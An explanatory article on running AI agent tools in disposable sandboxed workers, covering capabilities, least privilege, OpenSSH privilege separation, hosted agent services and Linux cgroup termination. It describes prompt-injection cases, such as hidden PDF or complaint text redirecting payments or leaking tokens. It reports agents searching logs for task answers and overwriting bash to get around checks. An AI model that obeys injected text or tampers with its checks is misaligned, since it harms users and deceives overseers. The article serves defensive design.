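# Disposable worker processes for AI agent tool use: what killing the worker contains and what it does not

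## Agents, tools and the idea of a disposable worker

A disposable worker is a short-lived process, container or virtual machine that runs an AI agent's actions. A trusted program, the supervisor, launches the worker for one task, gives it the access the task needs, collects its result and kills it when the task ends. Engineers build agents this way because they cannot be sure that an agent will do only what its user asked, and a killed worker can take no further action. How much protection this gives depends on what the worker had access to while it ran and what it had already done before the supervisor killed it.

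### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a large language model connected to other programs, called tools, that can act on its output, for example by querying a database, changing a file or making a payment. The model itself only produces text. The developer gives it a list of tools, with a name, a description and an argument format for each. The model then responds either in ordinary prose or with a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.

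Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the loop. The developer's application sends the user's message and the list of tools to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the application reads the arguments, runs the operation, and sends a new request containing the conversation so far plus the result. The model may then call another tool. The loop ends when the model stops for a reason other than a tool call, such as having produced a final answer. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, so developers can put only the remaining tools into their own workers.

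A tool operation happens only when a program carries out the model's request, and whoever controls that program can refuse the request, narrow it or run it somewhere isolated. Looking up an order by its number has one narrow effect, but a shell command can start any program installed on the machine, and that program can keep opening files and network connections without further requests from the model. Where the command runs matters because inspecting it beforehand may not reveal what it will do.

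### Why a tool call can do harm

An agent can send something to the wrong place without anyone attacking it. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and then open one issue, a kind of report, in a software repository that the user names. If the extraction tool returns the PDFs' contents as one run of text, the model may mistake a table header for the repository's name and open the issue in the wrong project. If an attacker had hidden a line in one of the PDFs directing the agent to create the issue in the attacker's repository, the resulting tool call would look similar, since both calls use a permitted tool and a plausible name but go to the wrong destination.

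The hidden line is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material that the agent reads. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes how anyone who controls what a tool returns can embed instructions there that turn the agent away from its user's goal. Such instructions can appear in a web page or a customer's complaint. Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the user's request and the text of a document reaching the model through the same channel, which has no structure to keep them apart. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an old weakness of computers, which store programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker can sometimes get data to run as a program.

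Estimates of how often injection works vary with the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which made the attack easier, but an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and met criteria for concealing it. Even 0.5% is a concern for a company whose agent reads mail from strangers, since an attacker who sends 200 messages of that quality should expect about one to work.

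*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark run on 19 models, gives a higher figure. A language model acting as judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs on average, while a simpler heuristic gave 15.4%, so the measurement is uncertain by several points. More important for disposable workers than either average, GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, often treated injected instructions as legitimate preliminary steps and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. In many such runs, a supervisor that checks only whether the task was done correctly would accept the result and kill the worker on schedule without detecting the attack.

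### Processes, containers and virtual machines

If some harmful calls will get through, it makes sense to run every call where it can reach little. The smallest unit available for this is a process, a running program with its own memory and its own record of open files and connections. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps that record and controls the process's access to the hardware.

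A container is a process, or a group of processes, that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with separate files, process numbers and network interfaces. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes containers from virtual machines by their kernels. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it may let code in one container reach the others. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and code inside it must break through a further boundary to reach the host.

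That extra boundary used to be slow to set up because typical virtual machines took seconds to start. Firecracker, which Agache and colleagues built at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, runs lightweight virtual machines that leave out what short jobs do not need. By their 2020 figures, such a machine starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. For a two-minute task, the wait is about a thousandth of the running time, so it is practical to give each task a fresh machine and discard it afterward.

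Coding agents already work in roughly this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes agents like OpenAI's Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, an isolated environment with a separate copy of the files and limits on network use. It is more natural to dispose of the sandbox at the end of a task than after each tool call, because an agent that edits a file and then runs a test needs the edited file to still be there. *TideSand* (2026) describes sandboxes that keep files, running processes and memory from one turn of a task to the next.

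### Capabilities, handles and bearer tokens

Isolation determines where code runs, but the code's permissions depend on the rights the supervisor gives it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the holder may use the object it names. Here, a capability means a transferable right to perform specific operations on a specific resource, such as reading one file or issuing refunds from one account.

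Some capabilities exist only inside the operating system. When a Linux program opens a file, the kernel returns a small number, the file descriptor. Kerrisk's Linux manual page *open.2* describes this number as an index into the process's table of open files, and IBM's Unix documentation page *Using file descriptors* notes that each process has its own table. The number 3 in one process therefore has no connection with the number 3 in another. An attacker who learns the number gains nothing, because the right to use the file is held in the table entry. A capability of this kind is called a handle, and one process can pass it to another only through the operating system.

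*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for authorising access to online services, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in the same way as any other possessor, without proving that they hold a secret key. The token is a string of characters, so a worker can print it in a log, save it in a file or paste it into an email, and each copy works as well as the original. A service that receives the token checks whether it is valid, but does not check whether the worker that first received it is still running.

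Deleting a capability removes one copy of it, whereas revoking it makes it stop working for everyone who has it. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed that revocation is awkward while someone is using the resource. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that a file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work. A supervisor that kills each worker at a fixed time has decided in advance when to cut off access through the handles that only the worker holds.

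### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper apply directly to agents. One is least privilege, under which every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused.

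Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover startup, shutdown and recovery from failure as well as normal operation, and they saw that it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A bearer token that stays valid for an hour raises the same concern, because a service that accepts it after fifty minutes without asking the issuer again is relying on the issuer's decision to grant access at the start of the hour.

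Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles, including these two, as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that departs from one deserves a careful review, which may show that the departure does not matter.

Least privilege, applied to a single task, limits which resources the worker can reach, which operations it can perform on them, and for how long. For example, support staff may need to read an order while the case is open, but not to change it or to see the payroll. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, current guidance for companies that run agents in its cloud, recommends roles that permit only particular actions on particular resources, and temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, attaches the limits to each tool, using a token with an expiry time and a maximum number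 of uses.

A disposable worker mainly limits how long an agent's tool can act. A worker that is killed at 120 seconds can use all its permissions until then. If its payment token permits refunds of any size to any customer, an injected instruction can make it issue many such refunds in those two minutes. The supervisor has to restrict resources and operations separately, when it decides what access to give the worker.

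Even the time limit may be a poor fit. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent's capabilities should depend on what the user currently intends, not on how long a sandbox or session lasts. In their design, permission to create one issue expires once the agent has created it, even if the task continues. This seems right. Killing the worker after each task reduces how long it holds permissions it no longer needs, but it can still hold them until the task ends. Their evidence is still preliminary. Their checker accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-relevant events replayed from existing benchmarks, but they have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

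Zhang and colleagues put more weight on disposal itself. Their design discards the model instance along with its tools. A fresh "ephemeral agent" handles each task and ends with it, while a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. If an injection takes over the ephemeral agent, they argue, the malicious influence ends with that agent. This is convincing for instructions that exist only in the discarded conversation, but less so for their own example, in which a compromised flight-search tool returns a note instructing the agent to pay 500 dollars into an attacker's account. Ending the agent does not reverse a payment that has already gone through. The design has other parts to guard against such harm, including a firewall that checks the messages going in and out, and a filter on whatever the ephemeral agent returns.

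### A refund that takes two minutes

A small example shows each of these powers separately. An online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that an item arrived broken, and the shop's policy allows a refund of 40 dollars. The supervisor starts a worker at 0 seconds and kills it at 120 seconds, and the worker does four things in that time.

| Action | What the worker holds | What the action produces |
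|---|---|---|
| Reads the order database | A handle for an open, logged-in connection | A copy of the customer's details in the worker's memory |
| Edits the case file | A handle for a file in its workspace, the set of files it may read and write | A changed file, which the shop may keep for later tasks |
| Refunds 40 dollars | A bearer token for the payment service | A transfer recorded by another company |
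| Emails the customer | A bearer token for the mail service | A message on its way to someone else's inbox |

The worker might do all of this correctly, or it might misread the order and refund the wrong customer. The complaint might also contain hidden text directing the agent to copy the payment token into the case file. Some shops would keep the payment token out of the worker and let it only request the refund from a mediator, a trusted component that checks the request and makes the payment. But in the basic version, the worker holds everything in the table.

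The tokens also expire independently of the worker. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard is valid for 3,600 seconds, thirty times this worker's lifetime. A capability's exposure window is the time from when it is granted until nobody can use it any longer, and this window may end at a different moment for each row of the table.

By 121 seconds, the supervisor has killed the worker. Which of the four powers can someone still use, and which of the four effects remain?

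## The life of a worker, from launch to termination

What someone can still do at 121 seconds depends largely on how the supervisor set up the worker and how thoroughly it cleans up afterward. A supervisor that gives each task its own worker follows a cycle like this one:

```
run_task(task):
    env = create_environment(CLEAN_IMAGE)
    try:
        worker = start_paused(env)
        grant(worker, task.resources)
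        drop_inherited(worker, keep = task.resources)
        output = run(worker, task.call, limit = 120 seconds)
        return validate(output, task.result_format)
    finally:
        kill_all_processes(env)
        destroy(env)
```

The worker starts paused so it cannot run any code before the supervisor has fixed what it can access. The last two lines run however the call ends, even if the worker crashes, exceeds its time limit or returns a result the supervisor rejects. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a worker alive by making it fail in a way the supervisor's programmers did not expect.

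### What each step prevents

The clean image is a stored copy of the files that every worker starts with. If the supervisor instead starts a worker from the files the previous task left behind, the new worker can read the old one's data. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that agents look for such leftovers, searching log files and communication channels for answers to the tasks they were supposed to solve. DSec is the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, and one installation runs about three million sandboxes on a typical day. Agents also build many of the environments, so DeepSeek deletes the data they leave behind before saving an environment for later use.

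Without a list of granted resources, the worker can use whatever the supervisor can. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta describe Dynamic Workers, a Cloudflare service for running code that an agent has just written. The developer's program passes the code a set of objects, such as a chat room with methods for reading recent messages and posting one, and can block all internet access with a single setting. Varda and colleagues prefer these purpose-built interfaces to a filter on web requests, because a filter has to work out what each request would do, and a request has many headers and parameters that could change its meaning.

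The list of grants can be hard to write in advance. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent's code needed new software packages after the first step, because agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A supervisor can add grants as the need arises. If it instead starts by granting everything that might be useful, the list no longer limits the worker much.

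On Unix-like systems such as Linux, a new process begins as a near-copy of its parent. It has the parent's open files, user identity and environment variables, which often contain passwords and tokens. Unless the supervisor removes these before any untrusted code runs, the worker can use the supervisor's access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux process sandbox that makes each new process wait until its supervisor has attached the necessary controls.

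Without a time limit, a stuck or hijacked worker keeps its access indefinitely. A limit on idle time is not enough, because a busy worker never reaches it. The supervisor also needs to limit output, memory and the number of processes. One DeepSeek agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line until stopped, and DSec stored tens of gigabytes of the output.

The supervisor has to validate the worker's result because an attacker may control the worker. Malformed data could exploit a bug in the supervisor, and text could carry a prompt injection into the agent's next step. Checking the format can catch malformed data, but not a well-formed order number that belongs to the wrong customer.

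A worker that stays alive after returning its result keeps all its handles, and so does any background process that survives the kill. Destroying the environment removes what the worker wrote to disk. Some of DeepSeek's agents tried to overwrite bash, the program that runs shell commands, either to get around checks or to insert commands into later shell sessions. If the supervisor discards the environment, no later task will run the altered program.

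### OpenSSH's unprivileged child

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman built much of this cycle into OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network, and described the work in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). Before this change, OpenSSH handled each connection in a process with superuser privileges, which let it do anything on the machine. The same process read data sent by strangers, so a single programming error could give an attacker control of the whole computer.

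In their design, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child for each connection. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system and then switches to a user identity that nothing else uses. It changes the root directory first because only the superuser can do so. The child then handles the risky decoding of network data, and sends the monitor a request for anything that requires privilege.

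The monitor accepts only requests on a fixed list, and the permitted requests change as the login proceeds. At first, the child can request only parameters for setting up encryption and a signature that proves the server's identity, each once. Next it can check whether a username is valid, and only after that can it submit a password or key. If the child makes any other request, the monitor shuts down. The monitor does the signing and returns only the signature, so the child never receives the server's private key.

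After a successful login, the child sends its state to the monitor and exits, because an ordinary Unix process cannot take on another user's identity. The monitor then starts a second child, which takes on the user's identity and loads the state. The state includes the encryption keys, message counters, unprocessed network data and the compression software's working memory. Only the second child unpacks it, so corrupted data cannot harm the monitor.

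Passing on the state was the hardest part to build. The compression software needed a special arrangement of shared memory that outlived the first child. MIT CSAIL's *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, a set of lecture notes, records that OpenSSH's developers removed this arrangement in 2016, partly because the code was complex and had bugs. To do this, they stopped compressing data before login, which left less state to pass on.

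Counting the libraries OpenSSH relies on, 17,589 lines of code, or 67.7%, ran without special privilege, and 8,391 lines ran with it. If errors are equally likely in every line, about two-thirds of them would give an attacker no extra privileges. Provos and colleagues called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and their review of known flaws is more convincing. Three flaws could have given superuser access to someone who had not logged in: an integer overflow in code that processes network packets, a bug in the zlib compression library, and an error in challenge-response authentication. Two others, in OpenSSH's channel code and its handling of Kerberos login tickets, could have given an ordinary user the same access. The design would have contained all five, including some that nobody knew about when Provos and colleagues built it. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the design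 and 0.767 without it, a difference within the measurement error.

A contained flaw can still do harm. An attacker who controls the child can request a signature and use it to impersonate the server in another connection, but not in later ones, which need signatures on fresh random values. According to MIT CSAIL, the attacker can also send spam or attack other computers from the server, because the design does not restrict the child's network access. Least privilege would require a separate limit on network access.

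### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, describes a hosted service that makes a similar division for AI agents. The first version put the loop that calls the model, the session record and the environment for running the agent's code in one container. Editing files was simple because they were local, but when a container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session had stalled, engineers had to open a shell inside a container that often held a customer's data.

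The agent's code also ran in the same environment as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read that environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and run tasks in them.

In the current design, the loop runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. If the container dies, the loop passes the failure to the model as a tool error. If the model retries the call, the service can create a new container from a standard recipe. A durable log, stored outside both the loop and the container, records every event in the session, so if the loop crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

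*Tide* (2026) describes other hosted agent platforms, on which one small virtual machine holds the agent loop, its files and its tools. Killing that machine also kills the agent loop, the program that decides what to do next.

Anthropic keeps tokens out of the agent's reach in two ways. The first is for Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. During setup, the service uses the repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox, and configures Git there so that the agent can fetch and send changes without handling the token. For other outside services, it stores credentials in a vault, and the agent's calls go through a proxy. The proxy receives a token tied to the session, looks up the real credentials and makes the call without exposing them even to the loop.

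The Git arrangement would expose the token to code running in the sandbox if Git's configuration there contained it, and Anthropic does not explain how it prevents this. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) lists GitHub tokens among those in the vault, which would avoid the problem.

A simpler protection would be to limit the token's permissions and leave it in the container. Anthropic argues that this relies on assumptions about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and that such assumptions become less reliable as models improve. For example, a model with a token that only allows comments on support tickets could still use those comments to pass customer data to someone who can read them. The argument is sound, but it also applies to the proxy. A worker that cannot read the token can still have the proxy use it, so the operator still has to limit which calls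 the proxy will make. Keeping the token outside the container mainly prevents anyone from copying it and using it elsewhere.

Moving the loop also made the service respond faster. Anthropic reports that time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of its response, fell by roughly 60% at the median and more than 90% at the 95th percentile. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy in a repository, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the model can begin as soon as the loop has read the log, and the service creates a container only when the model calls for one.

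In its June post, Anthropic gives the same figures but says the container starts while the model reasons. Neither post gives times in seconds or the share of sessions that needed no container. The figures show that users see a response sooner, but a task that runs code may not finish much earlier.

### What a fresh worker costs

A supervisor can launch a new worker for every task only if workers start quickly enough, and faster options often provide weaker isolation. *SideKernel* (2026) classifies sandboxes by whether their boundary lies in a kernel shared with the host, a language runtime or a separate kernel. Dynamic Workers rely on a language runtime to keep programs apart. They use isolates, which are separate instances of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

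| Worker | Start-up time | Memory | Main boundary | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | About 6 milliseconds | No figure given | Shared kernel | Wang and Zheng, for their own Sandlock |
| Container | About 260 milliseconds | Hundreds of megabytes | Shared kernel | Wang and Zheng for time, Varda and colleagues for memory |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Under 125 milliseconds | Under 5 megabytes of overhead | Separate kernel | Agache and colleagues, for Firecracker in 2020 |
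| Isolate | A few milliseconds | A few megabytes | JavaScript engine | Varda and colleagues, for Cloudflare's service |

All these figures come from people with an interest in the comparison: three of the rows come from the developers of the systems they describe, and the container figures come from people promoting something lighter. The table also makes virtual machines look lighter than containers, but Huang and colleagues found that they start more slowly and use more memory. One of DeepSeek's servers has run 3,200 containers or 800 lightweight virtual machines. The discrepancy arises partly because Firecracker's 5-megabyte figure excludes the memory the guest system uses, and the host and guest may each keep a copy of the same file data in memory.

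There is more agreement about isolation. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. Cloudflare compensates with further defenses, including a second sandbox and security patches installed within hours. Wang and Zheng recommend a lightweight virtual machine rather than their own process sandbox when hostile customers share a computer. The design in *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every job its own virtual machine, using Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough.

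An agent can crash a shared kernel without attacking it. One DeepSeek agent, while searching every file from the root directory down, read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Any other container on that kernel would have stopped too. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which limits how far such a crash or a container escape can spread.

Start-up times measured on empty workers leave out much of the wait. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container whose files were not yet on the machine and loaded three common Python packages. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) found that start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110 between types of worker. On a heavier job that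 included copying a repository and running tests, a cloud virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as a hosted sandbox. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the type that started fastest.

These delays add up if every tool call gets a new worker. If each launch takes *F* seconds, a task with *n* calls spends *nF* seconds launching workers, compared with *F* if one worker handles the whole task. Fifty launches take 0.3 seconds with Sandlock, 13 seconds with a container that is ready to start, and 14.5 minutes with one that takes 17.4 seconds to launch. Cloudflare also lists a charge of $0.002 per new Dynamic Worker, which would add 10 cents to a 50-call task, though it waived the charge during the service's test period.

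Reusing a worker for another task is therefore attractive, but Varda and colleagues, who sell an alternative, warn that it compromises security. DeepSeek reuses containers for short jobs such as compiling code, with what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup" after each. That may be acceptable for a company's own test programs. If a shop reused workers for customer complaints, any file the cleanup missed could expose one customer's details to a worker handling another's case.

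A supervisor can avoid most of the delay without reusing workers by keeping a warm pool, a set of workers started early and left unused until a task arrives. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, describes such pools as a way to make it practical to create a new sandbox for each session. Graviet and colleagues suggest stocking the pool with workers that already contain the right repository or packages. This is safe if the supervisor put the material there, but not if an earlier task left it behind.

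The supervisor can also start a worker by copying a snapshot, a saved image of a container's memory after it has loaded its packages. Readie clones a separate container from a snapshot for each request and destroys that container afterward. In tests by Sivaraman and colleagues, restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 32-megabyte snapshot takes about 0.42 seconds. Loading a package missing from the snapshot adds time, 14.8 seconds in one example. Putting every package into one snapshot would slow down tasks that did not need them all, so Readie keeps several small snapshots and chooses the one with the lowest expected total time for restoring and loading. A snapshot must not contain data from any real task, because every worker cloned from it would receive a copy.

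### One worker per call, per task or per session

Using one worker per call limits access most tightly, since the worker that reads an order can be terminated before the agent decides whether to issue a refund. But the supervisor then has to pass any useful state from one worker to the next, as OpenSSH's monitor does at login. Some agents discard only part of the state between commands. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, describes mini-swe-agent, which runs each command in a separate subshell, so variables set by one command are gone by the next but changes to files remain. Five other agents in the comparison run all their commands inside a Docker container.

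Using one worker per task avoids passing state along, but the worker may hold its permissions much longer than the two minutes in the refund example. Huang and colleagues found a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes for DeepSeek's containers and 15.5 minutes for its lightweight virtual machines, while the longest-lived 1% lasted more than three hours. About 90% averaged no more than 5% of the processing power they had requested, because they spent much of their time waiting for the model. Such a worker is idle for most of the time it holds its permissions, which is a good reason to grant a sensitive permission only when the agent needs it.

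A session may contain several tasks for the same user. Managed Agents gives each session its own sandbox and saves the container's state when the session goes idle, so the user can resume later. Separate sandboxes protect users from one another, but a file that an injected instruction altered in the morning can still affect the same user's afternoon task. The service can replace a container at any time, but the operator has to decide when to discard its state.

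A sensible default is to use one worker per task, but a separate worker for each sensitive call, such as a payment or a message. Only those few calls then need an extra launch.

### Splitting one task among several workers

The refund worker holds all four of its grants for the full 120 seconds, a total of 480 grant-seconds. If the supervisor instead used four workers in turn, each holding a different one of these grants for 30 seconds, the total would fall to 120. This crude measure covers only the time that workers hold their grants, and a copied token may stay valid for longer.

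Splitting the work also limits the damage from prompt injection, which Wang and Zheng point out is greatest when one context combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. In the refund example, the worker that reads the complaint and the order could be given no network access beyond the database connection, and allowed to return only an order number and an amount. The mail worker could send messages but have no access to the database. If hidden text in the complaint took over the first worker, that worker could not email the customer's details to anyone. Sandlock supports this by running a task as a series of stages, each with its own permissions, which the kernel enforces. In one of its tests, a stage without permission to read a private directory could not read it, though a neighbouring stage could.

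The supervisor also needs to stop workers from gaining access by creating other workers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that treats each agent as a process with its own list of capabilities. A parent can pass on only the same or narrower rights, and a capability can have an expiry time and a limit on uses. When the runtime creates a process from a saved checkpoint, it removes any rights revoked since the save. Before starting agent-written code, it also sets up control over the whole tree of processes the code may create. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases, in a test suite built for the system. Zhang does not claim that the runtime isolates code as strongly as a kernel-level sandbox, so an operator would still need one underneath.

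Limiting each worker's permissions does not make the data passed between workers trustworthy. A hijacked reading worker can return the wrong order number, and the payment worker will refund that order unless something checks the number first. The separation between workers can also fail if a single model conversation directs all four and receives the full text of the complaint. The hidden instructions then reach the model, which can misuse each worker's permissions in turn.

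## What termination removes from the machine and what it leaves

On Linux, a supervisor ends each worker the same way, by having the kernel send it SIGKILL, a signal that a program cannot catch or ignore. The worker therefore cannot save its work first or, if it has been hijacked, keep itself running. The kernel then reclaims the resources it held for that process, but the process may have affected much more than those resources.

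### What the kernel takes back

The kernel releases the process's private memory and clears it before giving it to another program, so the next worker cannot read the old data. In the refund example, this removes the worker's copy of the customer's details and of its two tokens. If a worker crashes, however, Linux may save its memory to a file called a core dump, so the supervisor should turn core dumps off for workers that hold anything sensitive.

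The kernel also closes the process's handles. Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)* describes the same cleanup when a program ends itself. The kernel closes the program's open file descriptors, gives any child processes a new parent and notifies the program's own parent process. Closing the refund worker's database connection removes the worker's right to read orders, because that right existed only as an entry in the process's handle table. The database normally cancels any transaction the worker left unfinished but keeps the finished ones.

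Closing a handle can take an unpredictable amount of time if output is still on its way to a device, and systems differ in whether they cancel that output. Text that the program had buffered in its own memory but not yet passed to the kernel is lost, so a killed worker can leave a case file that stops mid-sentence.

The kernel also drops the worker's file locks, so the next program to open a file the worker left half-written may get no warning. Linux ties traditional record locks to the process and releases them when it dies. Locks made with the `flock` call belong to the open file and last until every process sharing that open file has closed it. Neither kind of lock repairs the file's contents. The usual protection is to write the new version to a temporary file and rename it over the old one once it is complete, so that readers find either the old version or the new one.

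### Killing the whole group

A worker is rarely a single process. Suppose the refund worker starts a shell, which starts a program to convert the customer's photograph of the broken item. If the supervisor kills only the worker's original process, the shell and the converter keep running. The kernel gives a process whose parent has died a new parent, either init, the first process on the system, or a nearer process that has registered for that role. A child process normally starts with copies of its parent's handles, so the photo converter may still have the database connection open at 121 seconds.

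A supervisor can send a signal to a whole Unix process group, but a hostile worker can escape it because, as Xen Project's *Killing Processes that Don't Want to be Killed* points out, an unprivileged process can change its own process group. Listing the worker's descendants and killing them one at a time is also unreliable, because any of them can start another process after the supervisor has made its list.

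Control groups (cgroups), which are sets of processes that the kernel tracks and limits together, solve this problem. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation, states that every new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at the time. To end the worker, the supervisor writes "1" to a file named `cgroup.kill`, and the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups below it. The kernel also handles processes that start others or try to change groups during the kill.

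Killing the group stops all of the worker's processes only if they could not leave the group beforehand. A process without superuser privileges can move a process between groups only if it can write to the membership files of both the destination group and the nearest common ancestor of the old and new groups. The supervisor can therefore let a worker sort its own processes into subgroups while denying it write access to the membership files above its own group. The superuser is exempt from these conditions, which is another reason not to run a worker as superuser on the host.

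A process namespace is another way to kill a group of processes together. The processes inside it have their own numbering, and the first, number 1, serves as their init. When init dies, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace and refuses to create new ones there, according to the Linux man page *pid_namespaces(7)*. A supervisor outside the namespace can kill init with SIGKILL, but processes inside cannot. A process also cannot move to a namespace further up, because its membership is fixed when it is created.

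After sending the signal, the supervisor must still check that the worker is dead. It reads the `populated` field in `cgroup.events`, which is 1 while any live process remains in the group or below it and 0 when none does. The kernel also sends a notice when this value changes. Under the first version of control groups, the kernel had to start a new process for each notice, but one supervisor can now watch many groups, according to the Linux man-pages' *CGROUPS(7)*.

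The field ignores zombies, which are finished processes whose parents have not yet collected their exit status. A zombie has no memory or open handles and cannot run again, so the supervisor can safely treat a group of zombies as empty. With these files, the last steps of a worker's life become:

```
end_worker(group):
    write "1" to group/cgroup.kill
    wait up to 10 seconds for "populated 0" in group/cgroup.events
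    if the group is still populated:
        mark this machine as unavailable for new tasks
        alert an operator
        return FAILED
    remove(group)
    return EMPTY
```

### Processes that do not die at once

That procedure has a time limit because a process can remain after receiving SIGKILL. Down (2024), in *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes*, traces one common cause to hardware that reads or writes the computer's main memory directly. If the kernel released the memory during such a transfer, the device might overwrite something else. The kernel therefore puts the process into uninterruptible sleep (shown as `D` in tools such as `ps`) until the device finishes, which may never happen if the device is faulty.

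Some processes marked D (uninterruptible sleep) do die when killed. Linux 2.6.25 introduced a killable form of this sleep, also marked D, for waits that the kernel can safely abandon if the program will never run again. In Down's tests, a process waiting for its child to finish died at once, while one waiting to write to a frozen filesystem survived SIGKILL until someone unfroze the filesystem.

A stuck process cannot run any more of its program's instructions, and if the wait ends, the kernel kills it before it can. But the operation it was waiting for may still complete, and the process keeps its memory, handles and locks until it dies. A replacement worker that opens the same files may then conflict with it.

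If processes remain after its final SIGKILL, the service manager systemd marks the service as failed and keeps the record of which processes are responsible. Rebooting would clear the stuck processes, but it is slow, interrupts everything else on the machine and may hide a driver bug. The supervisor could also stop counting a stuck process as part of the old worker and carry on, though Down warns that a new container may not be safe to start while the old one still holds resources. For a supervisor that gives out access to customers' data, failing visibly seems the better default.

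### What outlives an empty group

An empty group means none of the worker's own processes can act. The worker may still have left things that other processes can use, or arranged for them to do something later.

| What remains | Why killing the group does not remove it | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A file lasts until some program deletes it | Delete the workspace, or copy out only checked results |
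| Named shared memory | It can last until a program deletes it or the machine restarts | Give each worker a private area for shared memory, and destroy it with the worker |
| Handles passed to other processes | Each recipient has its own working copy | Keep workers from connecting to long-lived processes that accept handles, and stop any recipient as well |
| Scheduled jobs | The system's scheduler starts them later, outside the worker's group | Give the worker no access to a scheduler outside its own environment |
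| Work requested from a service | The service does the work in its own process | Restrict which services the worker can reach, keep a record of requests, and cancel unfinished ones |

A handle ends with the worker only if the worker is the last process that has it. Handles that the worker has passed to another process can outlive it, and they are easy to miss. Two processes on one machine can exchange handles through a Unix socket, a local communication channel. According to Linux man-pages' *UNIX(7)*, passing a file descriptor has the same effect as duplicating it into the other process's table. The recipient's entry still works after the kernel closes the worker's entry. The handle survives even if the worker dies after sending it but before the recipient has picked it up.

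If a program gives a socket a name in the file system, that name stays until a program deletes it, even when no process is listening any longer. Linux also has sockets whose names exist only in the kernel, and these disappear when the last reference to them closes.

Scheduled jobs and requested work both keep running after the worker is killed because a process belongs to the group of the process that created it. If the worker asks a build service at 119 seconds to compile a program, the build runs in the service's group and continues at 121. The supervisor has to ask the service to cancel it. If the supervisor restarts the task without checking, the service may do the same work twice.

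### What destroying a virtual machine adds

If the worker was a virtual machine, destroying it deals with most of the items in that table. The guest kernel disappears, along with all its processes, shared memory, local services, scheduled jobs and any handles the worker passed to another process in the same virtual machine. The host does not have to wait for a process stuck inside the guest, although the host program that runs the virtual machine can get stuck on the host's hardware.

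All of this assumes that the worker's isolation held while it ran, because code that escaped is outside what the supervisor destroys.

Anything stored outside the machine remains. If the operator attached a shared volume (a disk or folder that other machines can also use), the worker's changes to it are still there. A snapshot taken during a task is a greater problem, because restoring it brings back the running program, even if it was hijacked, and any token it was holding. The supervisor should delete such snapshots when it destroys the machine.

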